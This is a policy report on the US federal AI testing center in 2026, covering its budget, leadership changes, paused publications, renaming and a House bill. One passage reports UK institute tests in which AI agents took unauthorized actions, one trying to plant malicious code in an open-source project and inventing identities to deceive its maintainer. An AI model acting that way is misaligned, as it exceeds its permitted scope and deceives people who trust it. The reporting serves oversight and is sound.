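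The disadvantage was that companies now had two federal offices to deal with, when OpenAI had asked for a single "front door". Under the June order, a company with a powerful new model might send it to the Center for one set of tests and to the NSA for another. This would be a minor inconvenience if the two offices shared staff and results, but the order does not require them to.

### The restrictions on Fable 5

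On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Anthropic disabled two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. It had received an export control directive to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government could therefore still compel a developer to restrict a model, even though the June order created no licensing system.

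Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 to block a technique, described in a report by Amazon, for getting hacking help. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It also said that researchers from the Center had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

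That is high praise from a government tester, but it is not very informative. It apparently also covered the old safeguards, which Anthropic had just strengthened because of a known technique. The quotation also comes from Anthropic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributes the same verdict to the company. A success rate or a description of the attacks the Center had tried would have been more useful.

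The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement and the magazine's report show that the Center was still examining the safeguards on American models after Trump had given the new hacking tests to other agencies. Neither establishes that the Center's tests determined the decision to lift the controls.

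### Testing after the June order

The joint exercise with the UK institute in July 2026 is the best public evidence that the Center still had unusual access to American models. The two institutes ran American models with their safeguards switched off to compare them with Kimi K3. Ordinary customers can't switch off the safeguards, so the developers must have cooperated.

In the simulated attack on a company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, far ahead of Kimi K3. The most reliable model finished the attack in seven of ten attempts, and the second most reliable finished it in six. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that four publicly released closed models had now completed it at least once.

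These striking results for American models appeared, without the models' names, in an assessment of a Chinese model. At least the four American models that finished the attack were already on the market. The results confirm that the agreements still gave the Center special access, but not that it was seeing new models early.

The White House finished the details of its own hacking tests by 3 August, around the 60-day deadline and days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced this did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. More than a month later, the framework was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains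 hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the final version gives the Center a larger role than the order did.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, rates it as the company's first with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The June order was meant for models like this. The safety overview at the front of the report mentions external jailbreak testing but doesn't identify the testers, so it doesn't show whether the Center took part.

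Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is more explicit, listing the Center, the UK institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the organizations that have tested its models. But Anthropic gives no dates or model names, so although its relationship with the Center is well documented, the Center's role in any particular release of autumn 2026 is much harder to establish.

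Later that month Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, notes that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. The Center would be an obvious candidate to do the monitoring.

### More work, the same money

The first argument that the Center's capacity grew is that more organizations wanted to work with it. It went from two main partners in 2024 to five, including most of the companies that build the strongest American models. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, signed a memorandum for the Center to support evaluations of AI for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to commercial models. The Center also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit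 that develops software for studying data and models without exposing them. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

The Center still gets only $10 million a year, about what AISI had in fiscal 2024. Its work has since expanded to include three more developers, a series of Chinese models, standards for agents and evaluations for federal buyers. It has also lost staff, according to ABC News, so those who remain have less time for each job.

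The Center has more resources than its budget shows because its partners contribute to the work. Developers supply the models, other agencies lend experts, and Scale AI built the chemistry benchmark DualChem. This is an efficient way to run a small office, but it makes the Center dependent on what its partners choose to offer and least able to examine subjects that none of them wants to support.

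The government focused mostly on hacking in 2026. The June order covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. The Center can test for that danger under its own agreements, but without an equivalent threshold or 30-day schedule. The DualChem benchmark and the methods in the November draft on uplift show that the Center is still working on chemistry and biology, but the public has not seen it use either on a new American model before release.

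The Center's access to models has grown, but its importance within the government has probably shrunk. It can ask more companies for more kinds of tests than AISI could. But when a new model alarms the White House, the director of the NSA decides whether it is dangerous enough for special treatment.

Secrecy makes even this judgment uncertain. The NSA might be doing better hacking tests than the Center could, or the classified scheme might involve little actual testing. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same argument applies to tests whose methods and results are both secret.

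### Comparison with the UK institute

The UK institute has about eight times the Center's budget and publishes on a wider range of subjects. Some of the most detailed public information about American models comes from the British government.

| Subject | UK institute | The Center |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by American models | Published results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview by name | Published mainly as comparisons with Chinese models |
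| Overall trends in AI | A public report covering capabilities and safeguards | Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models |
| Chemistry and biology | Covered in the trends report | Advice on DualChem; draft guidance on uplift; a test of GLM-5.2's safeguards |
| Agents that break rules | Tests for cheating; a report on an incident during its own testing | A study of cheating in its own tests; advice on handling incidents |
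| Testing methods | A tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough | Drafts on benchmarks, statistics and uplift |

The UK institute found that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested at hacking, and the second to complete one of its long simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That information is as useful to American banks as to British ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is broader in scope than anything in the Center's charter. It reports that AI systems match or beat human experts in a growing number of fields, and describes it as plausible that this will lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years.

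The Center and the UK institute are closest in their work on methods, where the Center does very well for its size. Its draft on benchmarks became the main basis for the international network's guidance. The two offices differ most in their reporting on particular American models, which AISI and the UK institute published together in 2024.

The UK institute has also reported that something went wrong in its own hacking tests in 2026. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But testers could easily miss this kind of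 danger if they only counted solved hacking challenges.

The UK institute's larger budget did not guarantee it access to models before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Only selected American organizations could use the model at the time. This restriction can't fully explain the refusal, because the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organizations. Neither side said that their cooperation had ended.

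The Center has the same weakness because its agreements are also voluntary. But if developers or the government restrict more powerful models to Americans, the Center can still test them, whereas its richer foreign counterpart would need an exception.

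## Who directs the Center, and can it publish what it finds?

Formally, the Center answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. In 2026 White House officials took over some of that authority. According to press accounts, they removed one director after four days and ordered the Center to stop some of its reports, and in October they were planning to put three of its senior officials under their own supervision. The Center has continued to publish guidance, as well as assessments of Chinese models, but it has not published a separate report on an American model.

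### Three leaders in four months

Andrew Kane, the Center's chief of staff, spoke for the Center when NIST briefed its outside advisers in March 2026. The Commerce Department filled the director's job twice the next month.

Its first choice was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that Burns was removed after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused the military unrestricted use of its models. Transformer says Burns was removed four days into the job and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

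The Commerce Department gave no reason for the change, so its account doesn't contradict the Post's. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked somebody else, and that an official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction.

A director who had just left Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models. The usual remedy is to keep that person out of decisions about their former employer. Refusing to hire such people would especially hurt the Center, because few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test frontier models. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

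The department's second choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not described it as temporary in April, when it announced that Fall would be "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership. Representative Ro Khanna later cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. The evidence is weaker for Fall, since Commerce called his departure a resignation and no official gave a motive for removing him.

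Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department told Axios it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that Raman was still doing both jobs.

The turnover didn't stop the technical work. Two people familiar with the Center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models, and the Center's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute came out three days after Fall resigned. Having an acting director who also runs all of NIST probably hurts the Center more in disputes with other officials, such as over funding or whether it can publish a report, than in its technical work.

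### The reporting line to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, which attributed the plan to a White House official and did not name the three. The official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the Center's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

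In the same report, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the Center six months earlier, in about April. If that is right, Lutnick voluntarily gave up part of his control at around the time Burns lost his job. It would also explain how Cairncross, who has no formal authority over NIST, could tell its staff in June what not to publish.

Four weeks later, the AP cited two former officials who said that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the story's headline, staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the former officials described a request and "ongoing conversations".

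An informal reporting line probably exists, but the transfer of three officials was still a plan when Reuters described it. Neither account mentions an order, a published organization chart or other document moving the Center out of NIST, and NIST was still issuing the Center's publications in late November. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the Center.

The informal version could be more confusing. Raman answers to Lutnick, but if Raman's senior staff answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, it isn't clear who has the final say on a test result or a press release. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar to coordinate the government's work on AI, so at least four senior officials now have some claim to direct this small office.

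Kratsios is an odd choice to supervise a testing office, since in 2025 he wanted NIST to do less model testing. Much of the administration seems to have changed its mind after Mythos Preview, and he may have too.

### What publishing stopped?

In May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the Center's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements seem to still be in effect, since the testing continued.

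The instruction on publishing became public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order. The Center could still test models and share the results within the government. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, says the paused reports covered the capabilities of leading models.

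According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others in the administration thought Trump's order was giving a new group work the Center already did. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the pause. She said carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

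The AP wrote in November that the Center "has stopped publishing its research". That is hard to square with what the Center published:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The Center publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | The Center releases its assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July |
| 23 July | The Center and the UK institute publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
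| 17 September | The Center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 16 October | The Center, NSA and CISA publish practices for handling incidents |
| 8 November | The AP reports that publication has stopped |
| 24 November | The Center publishes draft guidance on measuring uplift |

Taken literally, the AP's sentence is wrong. The Center published at least four documents between the reported order and the AP story, and another one two weeks later. Further down, the AP says more narrowly that the Center stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, which fits the June accounts much better. A reporter could easily have missed some of the exceptions, because NIST's running list of AI news includes the Kimi K3 assessment but neither of those on Z.ai's models.

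The narrower claim also has a problem, because even before June the Center was publishing separate assessments only of Chinese models. The June order therefore either blocked reports on American models that the public didn't know were planned, or also covered Chinese models until somebody relaxed it. The five-week gap before the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with both.

In an appendix to its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also listed scores by name for the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including on hacking. Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed the White House, captured 57.2% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. The Center had supposedly stopped releasing capability findings like these.

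Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI did not name the American models in their Kimi K3 assessment. Perhaps somebody had objected to the appendix, or the developers had allowed the use of their models only if they went unnamed. The earlier document identified the model that was best at hacking, but an American bank reading the Kimi K3 assessment could learn only that the best model was American.

The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented Trump's order. The White House said it had finished the details of the testing scheme by 3 August, so a short pause could have ended then, but no separate report on an American model followed. Either the administration considers the order not yet fully implemented, or the pause has become permanent without an announcement.

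### The missing findings on propaganda

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised a different concern in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. The Center had measured how often earlier Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Khanna cited reports that its latest evaluations no longer included such findings, although under the AI Action Plan the Center was to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

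The report on GLM-5.2 has chapters on overall capability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship. The June order probably didn't cause this omission, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had already left the subject out on 1 May. The Kimi K3 assessment was a hurried look at hacking alone, so its omission of censorship means little.

The Center may have run the tests and withheld the results, dropped the tests to save time, or decided that hacking mattered more. The administration could also have wanted fewer public complaints about China during a negotiation, but nothing in the record supports that. Khanna asked whether the Center would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and the answer would have narrowed down these explanations.

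### Questions from Congress

On 26 June, within weeks of the halt, Republican Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to let the Center continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. His office addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy, which suggests that Budd already knew whom to ask. The letter predates August, when the AP says Congress became interested in the halt.

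Budd did not object to the National Security Agency's new role, and praised its expertise. He argued for openness in terms the administration itself uses. He said that published findings help other researchers and testing organizations build on the work, and that businesses had been able to avoid unsafe Chinese models because the Center had publicly described their weaknesses.

Khanna's letter was tougher. He gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of the web page on testing agreements and the blocking of reports.

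In a letter of 3 August, released through the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators asked which agencies and officials evaluated the risk of new models and decided on restrictions, and what part the Center played. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking, and how a company could contest a decision.

The senators' main argument was commercial. The Commerce Department had not published its evidence for the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic disabled for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The senators wrote that if customers can't predict when the government will impose such restrictions again, they may switch to Chinese models that Washington cannot turn off. They noted that shares in one Chinese lab had roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise may have had other causes, but the point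 about predictability is sound. Publishing test results would help, because companies that could see what the Center had measured would have some idea of what might alarm the government next.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

CBS News reported that the voluntary testing framework the White House completed in August was still secret in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for records about it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the case on 3 September, including the group's allegation that the secrecy could conceal manipulation or corruption. The allegation is a fair reason to want the documents, though it is not evidence that the secrecy conceals anything.

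The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office, which had helped stop the Center's reports.

The law allows agencies to withhold properly classified records, companies' trade secrets and some internal discussions, and a judge can review whether they used these exemptions correctly. The classified hacking benchmark would probably qualify. A description of the scheme's steps, or a list of the agencies that run it, seems less likely to help an attacker. AI companies are supposed to volunteer for the scheme, so they presumably know at least some of this already.

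Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may learn little about the Center's findings, because the case concerns the framework. The documents might show what the Center does within that framework. Trump's June order did not name a job for the Center, but Reuters wrote in October that the Center "plays a role" in the framework.

### Would being closer to the White House help?

The argument for moving the Center's leaders out of the Commerce Department is that they have not had much influence there. Transformer describes the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and business leaders. The Center had apparently tested the model days earlier. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration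 officials. None of this seems to have affected the outcome much. The Center also played only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Someone who reports to Cairncross would at least have a better chance of being present when decisions are made. The AP reports that some people think the move could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. More money is less likely, since Congress sets the budget, although a White House that valued the Center could ask for more. So far the main addition to the Center's $10 million appropriation has been a $10 million federal technology loan, spread over two years.

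Critics told the AP that the Center's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result. But the White House has already removed a director of the Center, reportedly over a past employer, and stopped reports. Such interventions would be easier if the Center's senior staff worked near White House officials.

In August the Commerce Department also deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. An episode at the Census Bureau prompted the story, but NIST belongs to the same department, so a tester at the Center pressured to soften a finding would have one fewer rule to cite.

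The Center can have influence in the White House and still be independent if an adviser there reads its results first and the Center remains free to publish them afterward. Political supervision is more worrying when the Center can't publish, because then nobody outside the government could notice if a finding had changed before it reached the president.

### What does secrecy protect?

Some of what the Center learns is dangerous to publish. If it described how testers got past a model's safeguards, others could do the same until the developer fixed the problem. The Center also sees unreleased products, and companies would stop sharing them if its reports revealed their plans.

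Most of these problems call for delaying or editing a publication. In 2025, the Center found a way to take over computers through ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before describing them publicly. Publishing a model's overall score on a hacking test is safer still, since knowing that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench doesn't teach anyone to write an exploit. The UK institute had already published its own results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

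What the administration let the Center publish is also hard to explain by security alone. The Center kept reporting which downloadable Chinese model was best at hacking and how its safeguards failed, though nobody can recall those models or reliably patch every copy. American companies can fix or withdraw their models, so publishing a weakness after a repair is much less risky for those. A better explanation is that the administration saw a benefit in publicizing the faults of Chinese models and mostly embarrassment in publicizing the faults of American ones. Confidentiality promised to developers may also account for part of the difference.

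Even if every test is excellent, keeping a report inside the government has a drawback, because critics can't examine the results. The Center published its numbers from the first DeepSeek evaluation, so critics could argue about the American models it chose for comparison, and their best points would help the Center design fairer comparisons.

It also lets companies choose what the public hears. In June, Anthropic quoted the Center's researchers calling the company's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Transformer found that the safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute but none by the Center. Outsiders can't tell whether the Center found none or reported them to the companies privately.

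The GLM-5.2 assessment is a reasonable template for a compromise. CAISI used private tests of hijacking, malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions. It reported how often the models failed but withheld the questions and the successful attacks. It could publish the same kind of table for an American model once that model is on sale.

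## Could the Center be changed again without Congress?

Yes, the administration already did so in autumn 2026, when it gave the Center its third name without a vote in Congress. A House committee had approved a bill that June to write the office's name and duties into law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department, not Congress, created AISI to carry out tasks from Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023), so no law prevented the department from changing it. In June 2025 the department announced the new name and duties "under the direction of President Trump" and cited no statute.

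A cabinet secretary can generally reorganize an office that the department created for itself, as long as the department still does whatever Congress requires of it. Lutnick could therefore make the 2025 change with a press release, and no statute had to change. He also didn't need to give public notice and take comments, as he would for a federal rule, because the charter binds nobody outside the government.

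Congress has passed laws about NIST's work on AI, but not about the Center. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to the laws governing NIST. Lutnick could not cancel Congress's instructions to NIST, such as the one to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, by renaming an office. But NIST could follow those instructions through its other laboratories if the Center did not exist.

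Spending laws give Congress less control. For fiscal 2026, it appropriated up to $10 million for the Center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That amount is a maximum, so a secretary who spent much less would face more political risk than legal risk, because the committees that provided the money would be annoyed.

### The "super intelligence" order

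The second renaming began in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". More than 50,000 people voted and 65% chose "super" (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

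An executive order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, agencies also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting" (quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order does not alter statutes, and agencies can leave existing regulations, contracts and grants unchanged.

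The technology covered is the same as before, because the order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. In the industry, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The government's term is much broader and would include a program that recommends films.

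The order gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. The deadline was 28 November. The order required him to send the proposal to the president, but not to publish it.

NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the afternoon after Trump signed the order, although the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Other agencies were less thorough. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a program as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

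The Center's own name change is harder to date, because the department seems not to have announced it. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, so NIST probably adopted it in the 13 days after the order. On 24 November NIST called itself "NIST CAISSI" when it asked for comments on its uplift guidance.

The Center's name puts standards ahead of innovation, the reverse of the order Lutnick used, though it may have been chosen only to keep the acronym close to the old one.

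### The two charters compared

The table compares the June 2025 statement with the text on NIST's website under the newest name.

| Part of the charter | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Industry's main contact for testing "commercial AI systems" | "Commercial SI systems" |
| Guidelines and standards | Work on standards with the Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations | Work on standards with "NIST staff"; "SI" for "AI" |
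| Agreements and evaluations | Focus on "demonstrable risks", with three examples | Same focus and examples; "SI" for "AI" |
| US and rival systems | Assess capabilities, adoption and competition | "SI" for "AI" |
| Vulnerabilities and foreign influence | Look for backdoors and other covert behavior | "SI" for "AI" |
| Coordination | Work with defense, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials | No change |
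| International work | Resist foreign regulation; seek dominance of AI standards with the Information Technology Laboratory | Seek dominance of "SI standards" with "NIST staff"; otherwise the same |
| Closing paragraph | The Center stays in NIST and coordinates with the Bureau of Industry and Security | Absent |

Whoever revised the text apparently replaced "AI" with "SI" and checked little else. The new text still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump had earlier ordered the government to call the Department of War.

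"NIST staff" is vaguer than the name of a particular laboratory, so the Center's managers have more choice about whom to work with. NIST may have made that edit before September. The paragraph missing from the web page came at the end of a press release, and omitting it does not move the Center out of NIST. But it was the only part of the 2025 text that promised the Center would stay there, and by October the White House was planning to bring three of the Center's officials under its own supervision.

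For now, the order's borrowed definition of "SI" keeps the Center's range of work unchanged. A narrower definition could shrink that range without a change to the charter. Representative Ted Lieu, who helped lead the 2024 House bill to authorize AISI, said in December that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. If the government adopted that meaning, the Center's duty to assess "the adoption of foreign SI systems" would no longer clearly cover a cheap, mediocre Chinese model that thousands of American companies had built into their products.

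The new vocabulary is also awkward for an office that writes standards, because the international committees the Center is supposed to influence write standards for "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state laws. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

### What the House bill would do

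On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had wanted to rename AISI in early 2025. The new name would bring back the initials CAISI. A 16 June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), still has the office's 2025 name in its entry for the table of contents.

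| Subject | The charter | The June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until the department changes it | Five years after enactment |
| Money | No amount | Authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Director | Not mentioned | The Commerce Secretary appoints one within three months |
| Tests under agreements with companies | Unclassified; cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples | Classified and unclassified; adds nuclear and radiological threats |
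| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary; the director gets no regulatory or enforcement power |
| Publication | Not mentioned | The director must publish standards and may publish evaluations |
| Other countries | Resist burdensome regulation; ensure US dominance of standards | May work with similar institutes, except in adversary countries |

The draft would give the director many familiar duties, such as evaluating frontier systems from the United States and its adversaries, comparing their progress, and helping NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. It also lists seven kinds of attack that the Center should help defend against, including jailbreaks, hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, and attempts to copy a model by studying its answers.

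The draft's biggest omission is the Center's duty to fight foreign regulation. Dropping that duty would remove the conflict between measuring American models and lobbying for the companies that make them. The draft also replaces "demonstrable risks" with risks to national or "economic security", which is broader, and lets the director evaluate any other AI system that seems relevant.

The director would also have 180 days to define a "covered frontier system". Trump's June 2026 order on hacking tests uses a similar term, "covered frontier model", and lets the head of the National Security Agency decide what counts as one. If the bill passed, two officials could end up in charge of separate government lists of dangerous models.

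The committee did not settle the Center's budget. Obernolte called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, somewhat more than the UK institute's budget, but withdrew the amendment. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. According to Roll Call, the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the figure later. The draft also lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew that amendment too.

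### Would the bill have prevented the recent changes?

If Congress had set the Center's name in law, the second renaming could not have happened, because Trump's order applies only as far as the law allows. A secretary also couldn't drop a duty that the law requires the director to carry out.

The bill would do much less to protect the people who run the Center. The Commerce Secretary would still choose the director, and the draft gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, but would risk being fired for publishing one against the secretary's wishes.

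The draft gives the director a place in any White House process that brings agencies together on AI policy, and lets the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These rights are modest, but the Center could have used them in June 2026, when Trump's order on hacking tests gave it no role.

The confidentiality rules would help companies more than the public. Information that a developer gives the Center would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Center could disclose it only with the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

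The last rule might be a mistake. A company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if the government can't use it against the company later. But if the Center found that the model could hack into power stations, the company could argue that export control officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security must ignore the finding. The draft protects information "shared with or provided to" the director, but doesn't specify whether that includes results from the Center's own tests.

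### Where the bills stand

There was no sign by early December 2026 that the full House had voted on Obernolte's bill. In June he was also working with Democrat Lori Trahan on a much broader draft, which combined a law for the Center with safety provisions for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act appears to be a later version of that draft. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote on the act and wanted to add language on containing AI models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He proposed the addition after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. There was no sign by December that the act had become law.

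Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and would then have to start again.

Putting the Center's future into the broader bill ties it to limits on state AI laws, which are much more divisive than Obernolte's separate bill. Nobody on the Science Committee voted against the separate bill. A member who likes the Center but wants states to keep their own rules would find the broader bill harder to support.

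### Should Congress write the Center into law?

The argument from stability is strong. The name CAISI lasted only about 16 months. Renaming an office doesn't stop its work, but developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model, and researchers deciding whether to leave a well-paid job, would like to know that the office will be doing the same work in three years.

A statute would authorize the $20 million but not guarantee it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less. The figure would mainly help the Center's supporters argue for funding in budget negotiations.

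The bill would only partly help the Center's independence. It would require the secretary to appoint a director and report to Congress every year on the Center's budget and priorities. Lawmakers would then find out sooner if the Center's work had changed, but the same officials would still be in charge.

One argument against a statute is that it would fix the Center's duties while the technology is changing quickly. A law written in 2023 might have barely covered AI agents. The draft mostly addresses this by letting the director update the definition of a frontier system and take "any other action" the Center's purposes require. The five-year limit would also force Congress to reconsider the law, though it weakens the stability the law is meant to provide. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the Center's legal protection would have expired in December 2031, less than three months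 into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

Opponents might also fear a step toward mandatory testing. Senator Cruz objected in 2024 to putting a "radical" institute into law. An office with a legal definition of frontier systems and an established testing process would be easier to turn into a regulator. The draft explicitly rules out regulatory power, but a later Congress could remove that sentence. People who want mandatory tests object that the bill would confirm in law that a company can refuse.

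Even without a law establishing the Center, the government could still compel companies through export controls, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.
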